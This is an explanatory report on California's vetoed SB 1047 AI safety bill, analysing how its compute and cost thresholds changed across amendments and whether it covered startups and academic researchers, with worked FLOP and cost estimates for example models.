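# Did California's SB 1047 Cover Small Startups and Academic Researchers?

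## The bill and the claims about who it covered

SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required developers to test whether these models could cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, take precautions, and report on both to the state Attorney General. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

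Much of the dispute was about whom the bill covered. Investors, startup founders, some prominent computer scientists and several members of Congress warned that it would burden small companies and university researchers. Wiener replied that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The disputed definition is based on numbers of computations and dollars, and is hard to follow without some idea of how a developer makes a model.

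### Training, weights and FLOP

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train a model, computers run it on a large body of data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A startup that sells software to hospitals might fine-tune a general model on medical text, usually with a small fraction of the computation used to train the original.

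To do this freely, the startup needs the weights. Some developers keep theirs private and sell access to the model as an online service. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the model, run it and fine-tune it. These models are called open-weight, though most people in the SB 1047 debate used the looser term "open source". Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave Meta and the French company Mistral as examples in the firm's Q&A *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Midha said their published weights let startups build on an investment they could not make themselves.

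The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Each one is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the bill's main threshold was 10^26 of them. Midha compared training FLOP to the amount of steel in a vehicle, which separates a truck from a sedan but reveals little about what either can do.

A total of this sort is easy to confuse with a speed, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). The interviewer in Midha's Q&A made this mistake, putting the threshold at 10^26 operations "per second". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in a letter to Wiener, gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second would need less than twelve days if it could run at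 its theoretical maximum throughout.

### What the bill required

The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Fine-tuning a covered model could also produce a new one, if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Earlier versions of the bill defined the term differently. The definition did not depend on the developer's headcount, revenue or age, and the bill had no separate exemption for startups, so a small company avoided the duties only if its models were below the thresholds.

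A developer's obligations began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers as capable as foreign intelligence services, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", how those tests accounted for other people later modifying the model, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, and publish a copy with trade secrets and similar material blacked out.

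The bill limited "critical harm" to mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did the same; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm caused by information from a model if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

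Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Some of these duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions that did not count as new covered models. This matters to the argument about open-weight releases because a developer cannot supervise what others do with weights they have downloaded.

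From 1 January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an injunction.

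A few provisions concerned people other than developers. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. It also protected employees from retaliation for telling the state about dangers. Finally, it provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener said would help startups and academic researchers, though the cluster would have remained only a plan unless a later state budget funded it.

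### From introduction to the Governor's desk

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Democratic senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern joined as coauthors. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose or promote it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* lists SB 1047's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

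The Senate approved the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Startups organised against it afterwards, while the Assembly was considering it. Large companies also lobbied against it, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes hostile letters from Meta and Google. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so a critic writing in June and another writing in late August were describing different versions of the bill. The Assembly passed the last version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

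### Four kinds of claim

Critics who argued that SB 1047 would hurt startups and researchers made different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle another. For example, the cost of a startup's training run helps show whether the startup had duties under the bill, but not whether a large company would keep publishing the weights that the startup builds on.

Some critics claimed that the bill would cover startups or academics directly, because they would themselves be training covered models. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener on 2 August 2024 that "SB 1047 applies to startups because of its arbitrary and shifting threshold". The firm had a stake in the bill, with investments in nearly 100 AI companies by its own count.

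A company that never trains a large model from scratch might still come under the bill by adapting someone else's. The same letter described the law as covering "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". If that were right, the number of regulated companies would depend on how many build on large models, as many startups do.

Critics also warned that the thresholds might spare small developers in 2024 but cover them a few years later, either because technology had advanced or because a state agency had used its power, starting in 2027, to change the compute thresholds. In the Q&A of 19 June 2024, Midha predicted that the 10^26 threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the technology giants.

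The remaining claim is that small developers would suffer from how the covered companies responded, even if the bill did not cover small developers themselves. Lofgren (2024), a member of Congress from San José and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this case to Wiener on 7 August. She argued that smaller companies had access to advanced models only because bigger ones had released them, and that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse downstream. "The natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models", she wrote. Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, made the same argument on 23 August in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Brooks accepted that the bill was aimed at the largest firms but feared for the independent researchers and small businesses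 that depend on open releases.

Many of the best-known statements combine these claims or leave it unclear which one is meant. In June 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter opposing the bill, signed by more than 140 founders. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called it "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) quoted several of the letter's passages in order to rebut them. One made a broad claim of direct coverage, that courts could read the bill as applying "to even pedestrian software". Another said the shutdown requirement might in effect ban open releases. A third, which matters to a startup only if the bill covers it, was that founders "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their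 software", because the June text required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued the case for university researchers in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, which Fortune published on 6 August. Li (2024) predicted that the bill would damage academia and "little tech", but granted that academic models were then below the threshold. She expected the harm to come partly from a loss of open models and partly from the bill covering universities' own models in the future, if public investment let them train much larger ones. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, later referred readers to the article.

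Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and runs an AI investment fund, objected mainly to the bill's effect on open source. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an early letter to readers, he argued that builders of large models could be liable for uses they had no practical way to prevent, and that open-source developers were the most likely to suffer. On 29 August, in the TIME article *The Problem With California’s AI Bill*, Ng (2024) urged Newsom not to "stifle innovation, kneecap open source, and impede market competition".

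Apart from Lofgren, the politicians were less specific. On 15 August, SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, as saying the bill would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses". His words fit any of the four claims. Pelosi said on 16 August that legislation should enable "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate, and called SB 1047 "more harmful than helpful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Khanna, Lofgren and six other Democrats in Congress also warned Newsom in a joint letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California.

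On 11 August, Wiener (2024) disputed the claim that the bill covered small developers. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* states that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, or derivatives that someone had overhauled at significant expense, and that it "does not apply to startups or smaller companies".

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill for different reasons than the startups had for opposing it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that by focusing on "only the most expensive and large-scale models", the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". "Smaller, specialized models", he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He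 also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

In his message, Newsom mentions possible harm to innovation but does not claim that SB 1047 covered startups or universities. He and Wiener both describe the bill as applying to the largest models. Newsom considered this a defect because it left out smaller models. The founders who signed the Y Combinator letter had opposed the bill, arguing that it would cover them.

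## Which version of the text a claim was about

In May 2024, a critic could correctly say that SB 1047 might one day cover a startup that had trained a model for $10 million. That stopped being true on 5 June, when Wiener rewrote the definition of a covered model. The same rewrite made the supporters' best-known claim true, that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. The figure had circulated from the start. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's summary dated 8 February, stated that models above the threshold "would cost over $100 million to train", but this was only an estimate of the price of 10^26 FLOP. The definition contained no dollar figure until June, so a developer who did the same training for $60 million would have had the same duties as one who paid $100 million.

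Checking a claim about coverage therefore starts with its date. LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024, and the table shows the most relevant ones.

| Version (2024) | Training threshold | Fine-tuning threshold | Cost floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or similar expected performance on common benchmarks, or otherwise similar general capability | None | None |
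| 8 April | More than 10^26 FLOP, or enough to be expected to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 on common benchmarks | None | None |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 25 percent of the FLOP used to train the original model | $100 million for training |
| 20 June | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | $100 million for training |
| 3 July | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | $100 million for training |
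| 19 and 22 August | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning |
| 3 September (enrolled) | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning |

In the February and April versions, a model was covered if it met any one of the alternatives in the second column. From 5 June, a model trained from scratch had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor. "None" in the fine-tuning column means that a modified copy of someone else's model remained a "derivative model" no matter how much it was fine-tuned. Under the versions from 20 June onward, a state office could change the FLOP figures starting in 2027.

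The versions missing from the table barely changed the definition. The March text already had the April wording, apart from a stray "in 2024" after the 10^26 figure, which, read literally, could have limited the compute threshold to models trained that year. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the drafters had meant to remove the words earlier, and they did so on 8 April. The wording they deleted on 5 June was identical to the April wording.

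Matching a claim to a version takes some care because people often described changes before the Legislature printed them. Wiener announced the $100 million floor at a public event shortly before it appeared in the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, sets out wording that entered the bill two days later.

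Most of the critics' statements described earlier came after the floor was in place. Midha's Q&A appeared while the 5 June text was current. Andreessen Horowitz's letter, Li's article, Lofgren's letter and Wiener's August reply were about the 3 July text. Brooks's article and Ng's TIME article came after the last amendment.

### A fixed standard and falling costs

The 8 April text covered any model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP. Under what this report calls the similar-performance clause, it also covered a model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The clause measured performance by benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions and tasks that developers use to compare models. Wiener described the threshold the same way at a legislative hearing, as "10 to the 26th flop, or a system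 of similar capability", according to a transcript on CalMatters.

The 7 February wording was looser. It left the comparison to "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations", and added a category for models that fell short on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability". The California Legislature's April text dropped that category. In June, *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, still reported the fear that the bill would cover smaller models that did worse on any given benchmark. The article describes the 5 June amendment carefully, but that fear fits the February text better than the text the amendment replaced.

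A clause of this kind makes sense if a model's danger depends on what it can do. Without one, a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the compute threshold. But the clause compared every future model with the models of 2024. As developers clean their data, redesign their networks and find better training procedures, they need fewer operations to reach the same score. The compute and money needed to meet the 2024 standard would therefore fall year after year.

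Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the FLOP needed to match a given model every year, and that 10^26 FLOP always costs $100 million. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25 FLOP and $10 million after about three years and four months. A startup that spent this sum in 2028 would have used a tenth of the compute threshold, but the similar-performance clause would have covered its model. The clause had no lower limit, so it would still have covered a matching model after another three years and four months, when the cost would be $1 million. If the price of each operation also halved every year, the cost would reach $10 million in twenty months.

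By then the startup's model would probably be unremarkable. If the largest companies had kept making their training runs larger, it would be several generations behind theirs. The law would still cover the startup, even though it was written for the most powerful models in existence.

The clause's benchmarks had to measure general performance, so a startup that trained a narrow model to read X-rays would not have met the test, however good the model was at that task. A company that paid for access to another firm's model would not have met it either, because it was not training one. The standard was also unclear. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm writing in July, found that no existing model came within the bill's compute threshold, and gave an estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP for the largest training run so far, that of Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer applying the clause that spring would have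 had to compare its model with one that nobody was known to have trained.

### The exemption for models judged safe

Until 20 June, a developer could avoid most of the duties for a covered model by certifying that the model was not dangerous. In the February text, this was a "positive safety determination", and every developer of a covered model had to work out before training began whether it could make one. The 16 April version renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

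To meet this strict standard, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A model had a hazardous capability if it could help cause much the same disasters that the final text called critical harms, and if causing them would be significantly harder without a covered model.

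Under the April text, a developer could also claim the exemption if its model would score lower than another model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The other model had to be either a non-covered model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or a covered model that already had an exemption.

The startup in the example would have gained little by comparing its model with an uncovered one. Its own model was covered because it performed as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, and any model that beat it on every benchmark would normally be covered for the same reason. The startup would have needed to compare its model with a stronger one whose developer had already obtained an exemption. If the startup's model beat that one on even one relevant benchmark, perhaps because the startup had concentrated on programming, it could not have used the shortcut.

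A developer claiming the exemption had to send a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, and give the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not qualify before training could still train the model if it first took precautions much like those in the final bill. It then had to test the finished model. If the results were good enough, it could claim the exemption with a certificate that described its methods and results.

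The February text of SB 1047 made no allowance for honest mistakes. By March, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported, the bill treated a developer who had made a good-faith error as having complied if the developer reported the error within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. This protection was narrow, since a developer might easily discover a dangerous capability in the second month. A developer also could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that overlooked risks that a comparable developer or a body such as the federal AI Safety Institute had already identified when the model was released. An honest mistake in the certificate would not have been perjury, however, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false.

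Critics saw the exemption itself as a burden. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called it a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, but could find out only by training it. The Chamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". This was an overstatement, because a developer without an exemption could train a model after taking the precautions. But those precautions were the burden for a small company, which could either swear to a prediction about a model that did not exist yet, or set up a safety programme designed for the largest companies and hope to be released from it later.

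Until 16 April, a developer making the determination also had to incorporate all "covered guidance", which included federal standards, industry practice and any safety standards that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognised. The April amendment narrowed this to guidance relevant to hazardous capabilities. A developer with an exemption still had to report some safety incidents and, if it sold access to the model, publish a price list.

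The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the exemption worked very well for models that the definition had covered unnecessarily. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a response to the 5 June amendment, Mowshowitz wrote that if a model was behind others already known to be safe, "all you had to do was point that out". On this view, a startup several years behind the leaders would have filled in a form and continued its work.

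How easily a startup could have claimed the exemption would have depended on whether a larger developer had already certified a stronger model. If one had, the startup could have pointed to that model with little effort, which fits Mowshowitz's description. If the stronger models all had hazardous capabilities, none of them would have had an exemption, and the startup would have had to prove its own model safe from scratch. The Chamber's complaint has more force in that case, which is plausible because the bill's supporters expected frontier models to become dangerous.

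On 5 June, before anyone could find out, the drafters relaxed the exemption's standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The same amendment removed the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but the shortcut still referred to the benchmarks in that definition.

The 20 June version removed the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and saw little sense in fully exempting some models when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model then had the full duties. This would have been a serious change for startups if the similar-performance clause had still been in the bill, but the $100 million floor had already replaced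 it.

### Who counted as a developer

A company had duties under the early versions only if it was the "developer" of a covered model. They defined a developer broadly, as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for an artificial intelligence model". But from the day Wiener introduced the bill, the definition excluded several groups, including "an application developer using sourced models" and "an end-user".

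This exempted most AI startups, which build products on models that other companies have trained. A company that sold a legal research tool running on an OpenAI model was an application developer, and the law firm that bought the tool was an end user. Neither had to certify anything, even if the underlying model was covered.

The status of a startup that downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it was less certain. The bill did not define "application developer", and a company that had changed a model's weights might also count as the creator or owner of the modified model. Still, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative, and the main duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives. The startup could expect conditions from the original developer, who had to impose "reasonable requirements" on developers of derivatives to prevent critical harm.

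The exclusions also risked exempting large AI companies. Because the list included "a computing cluster", the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its own next model. The version of 20 June dropped the list and defined a developer as the person who trains a covered model or does enough fine-tuning to create one. Anyone checking a claim about application developers against a later version will therefore not find the words that excluded them in the spring, but those developers remained outside the bill because they did not do the training.

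### The amendment of 5 June

When Wiener announced the cost floor, he explained that he wanted to stress the bill's focus on the "absolute largest models" and said "I want this to be light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is ‘not looking to cover startups’*. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, added that the definition was meant for "an extraordinarily small number of companies". After the amendment, Wiener argued that it left startups "free to innovate without any new burdens", MultiState reported.

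The California Legislature's 5 June text removed the similar-performance clause from the definition and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. A model now had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, whereas before it had needed to meet only the computing threshold or the similar-performance test. The startup that matched a 2024 frontier model for $10 million was now outside the definition because it had used too few FLOP and spent too little. A company that used 2×10^26 FLOP in a later year, after the price had fallen to $60 million, was also outside it. Under the May text, both would have been developers of covered models.

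Mowshowitz objected that the new definition would become weaker as technology advanced, whereas the old one had become stricter. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead", he wrote, because he expected the price of that much computing power to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that it already cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, and a developer could train any model up to that size without being covered. If the price then halved, the limit would double to about 2.9×10^26. Better algorithms would also get more capability from each operation, so the most capable uncovered model would improve for both reasons. From 2026, the bill would also raise the $100 million threshold each year for inflation.

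He did not expect the $100 million floor to matter much in practice. The largest companies would soon be spending far more than that on a model, so they would remain covered. A developer who spent less would usually be behind them and could have claimed the exemption under the old text anyway. But he thought the floor settled the argument about small developers, and he called it "Obvious Nonsense" to claim after the change that the bill would affect academics or small businesses.

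He was right about direct coverage of companies that train models from scratch. A startup could be covered, but only if it spent more than $100 million on the computing power for one model. His conclusion was otherwise too broad, because fine-tuning had no dollar floor of its own until August, and the bill might affect a small business it did not cover, for example if a larger company stopped releasing its model weights. Still, a bill supporter's complaint that an amendment went too far is good evidence that the amendment was a real concession. MultiState found the same worry among other advocates of regulation, who thought the floor reduced the bill's intended scope and how long it would remain useful.

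### Which early objections were fair

The fairest objection to the text before June was that it could eventually cover startups. The similar-performance clause made this possible if training methods kept improving. Supporters could not answer by citing the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP, because the clause was written for models that used less. They could reply that such a startup would probably qualify for an exemption. That would have lightened its duties, but the startup would still have had a covered model, a certificate to sign and a legal question to pay someone to answer.

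Complaints about uncertainty were also fair. A founder deciding in April 2024 whether to train a general-purpose model could not look up the performance level that would bring the model under the bill, and the compute needed to reach that level would change from year to year.

Claims that the bill already covered ordinary startups in spring 2024 were wrong. No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, and with the methods available then, matching the performance of a model that size would have taken close to 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly $100 million. Claims that the bill would regulate every company that used AI were also wrong, because it excluded application developers and end users.

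The objection based on the similar-performance clause stopped applying on 5 June, when the clause was deleted. Critics who argued in July or August that the bill would eventually cover small developers needed a different reason.

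## Testing a training run against the compute and cost thresholds

From June 2024, whether SB 1047 covered a newly trained model depended mostly on two thresholds. The training had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and the computing power had to cost more than $100 million.

The dollar figure measured the market value of the computing power, which could differ from what the developer had actually spent. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, used average cloud prices when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. A company that trained on its own chips would therefore have used the cloud rental rate, as would a startup using free cloud credits. The developer also had to calculate the figure in advance, because the first duties applied before training began.

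### Estimating the compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Training on one token takes about six operations for each weight. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those models only the weights in use count.

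If the developer has not published these figures, the hardware offers another route:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at that speed for 95 days would perform about 6.4×10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 operations, which implies a utilisation of about one third.

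Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off. When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated this way at 5×10^25 FLOP could therefore have used more than 10^26. The developer would know the figure much more precisely, and the bill relied on the developer's own figures.

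### From FLOP to dollars

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for large training runs in 2024. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly used. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require roughly 32,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing power would cost about $140 million.

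The $140 million estimate depends heavily on two assumptions, the $2 hourly price and the 40 percent utilisation. At $3 an hour the cost is about $210 million, and at $1.40 it falls just under the floor. At $2 an hour but 30 percent utilisation, it is about $185 million. Using 8-bit numbers can roughly double an H100's speed, which would halve the cost without changing the number of operations. A developer could then use slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and remain outside the bill because the run cost only about $70 million.

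Published estimates from 2024 of the cost of 10^26 FLOP also vary widely. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's compute estimates (2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10^25 for Gemini Ultra) gives about $190 million and $60 million per 10^26 FLOP. Jack Clark's $70 million and Akin Gump's "over $100 million" do not narrow the range much.

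A round figure of $100 million per 10^26 FLOP is within this range and easy to use. At that price, 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million and 10^24 costs $1 million. The figure may be somewhat low for the bill's purposes, because Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average as their own method. This hardly matters for the models of 2024, because the bill did not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever it cost.

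### What the text left unclear

The $100 million threshold covers only the price of a "quantity of computing power", so salaries and data licences do not count towards it. Cottier and colleagues examined four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that pay for research staff, including shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs. A company could therefore spend $150 million on developing a model and still be well below the threshold.

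SB 1047 did not say how to count computing power used in crashed runs, abandoned runs or small design experiments, and because the governor vetoed the bill, no court or agency ever had to interpret it. The definition refers to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power, which most naturally means the operations that produced that model's weights. On that reading, if a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the operations before the crash count because they contributed to the final weights. Operations in an abandoned run whose weights are discarded probably do not count, and neither do those in small experiments to choose a design.

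Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. If all of it counted, a model with a final run of only 2.5×10^25 FLOP could in principle reach the compute threshold.

Developers also usually train a model further before release, for example to follow instructions. *Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), read the $100 million as including the developer's own fine-tuning costs. That seems right, since the released model was "trained using" that computing power too, but the bill did not expressly require adding the stages together. It also did not specify how to average cloud prices, although an hour on an H100 costs more on demand than under a long contract, and older chips have different rates. The bill did not explain how to treat a run that a developer planned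 below the threshold and then decided to extend.

A developer near either threshold would have needed a lawyer to determine whether the bill applied, and a cautious developer might have complied without being sure. These ambiguities would not have affected a developer using a tenth of the threshold or less.

### Four examples

A startup that trains a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3×10^24. The run uses about 6 percent of the compute threshold and costs $6.3 million at the reference price, or about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. It is ambitious for a startup and comparable to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Epoch AI estimates used just under 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold of 10^26 with a model of this size, the startup would need about 240 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many. Even if experiments and failed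 runs quadrupled the total compute, the startup would use about a quarter of the threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was the largest open-weight model in the debate. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate, and a cost of $38 million at the reference price. On the ordinary reading, the bill would not have covered the model, but counting experiments could change that result. If all of Meta's development work counted and came to four times the final run, the total would be about 1.5×10^26 FLOP and $150 million.

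The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, three months after the veto. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6×10^25 FLOP, still below the threshold. The company put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. That is higher than the reference price implies but far below $100 million.

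In the fourth example, Y Combinator warned in its letter that a "frontier model" designation could apply to Google's search algorithm or any social media recommendation algorithm. Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". That answer was weak, because the bill's title contained nearly the same words and the June text created a Frontier Model Division. His other answer was better, because although the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include many ranking systems, the bill covered only models above both thresholds.

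Suppose a social network's recommendation system uses a billion parameters for each prediction and learns from ten trillion user actions a year. The same rough formula, with user actions in place of tokens, gives 6×10^22 FLOP a year, which would cost about $60,000. Companies often keep training such systems for years, and the bill's text did not settle whether the operations would accumulate. Even if they did, this system would take about 1,700 years to reach the threshold, and one a hundred times larger would take 17 years. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP contains no search or recommendation systems, although companies have little reason to publish details of theirs. If Google used a covered language model in its search engine, the bill would have covered that model because of how Google trained it, but not the rest of the search software.

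| Example | Training FLOP | Share of compute threshold | Cost at reference price | Covered by the June–September 2024 texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3×10^24 | 6% | $6.3 million | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 38% | $38 million | No, unless experiments count |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 3% | $3.3 million | No |
| Recommendation system, one year | 6×10^22 | 0.06% | $60,000 | No |

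In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used about a fifth and Gemini Ultra half, so the largest companies, though not startups, were closer to the threshold than the committee suggested.

### Did startups' training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million?

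Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener on 2 August 2024 that the $100 million cost floor was "largely meaningless", because "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". If this had been true, the floor would have protected hardly anyone who trained models. As evidence, the firm said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

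But a company spends the money it raises on more than the compute for one model. It also pays for salaries, data, offices and the computing power to serve customers, and often for several models. If the company buys chips, the purchase can cost many times what a single training run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which its owner could reuse, cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times their estimate for the training run itself.

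If a startup raises $150 million, puts it all into one model and spends a quarter of it on staff, it has about $112 million for computing. If experiments and failed attempts use as much computing power as the final run, the final run costs about $56 million. Cottier and colleagues' ranges would allow a more extreme case, in which cash pay for staff takes only a fifth of the budget and experiments use only a fifth as much computing power as the final run. The final run would then just reach $100 million, and the startup would have no money left to do anything with the model.

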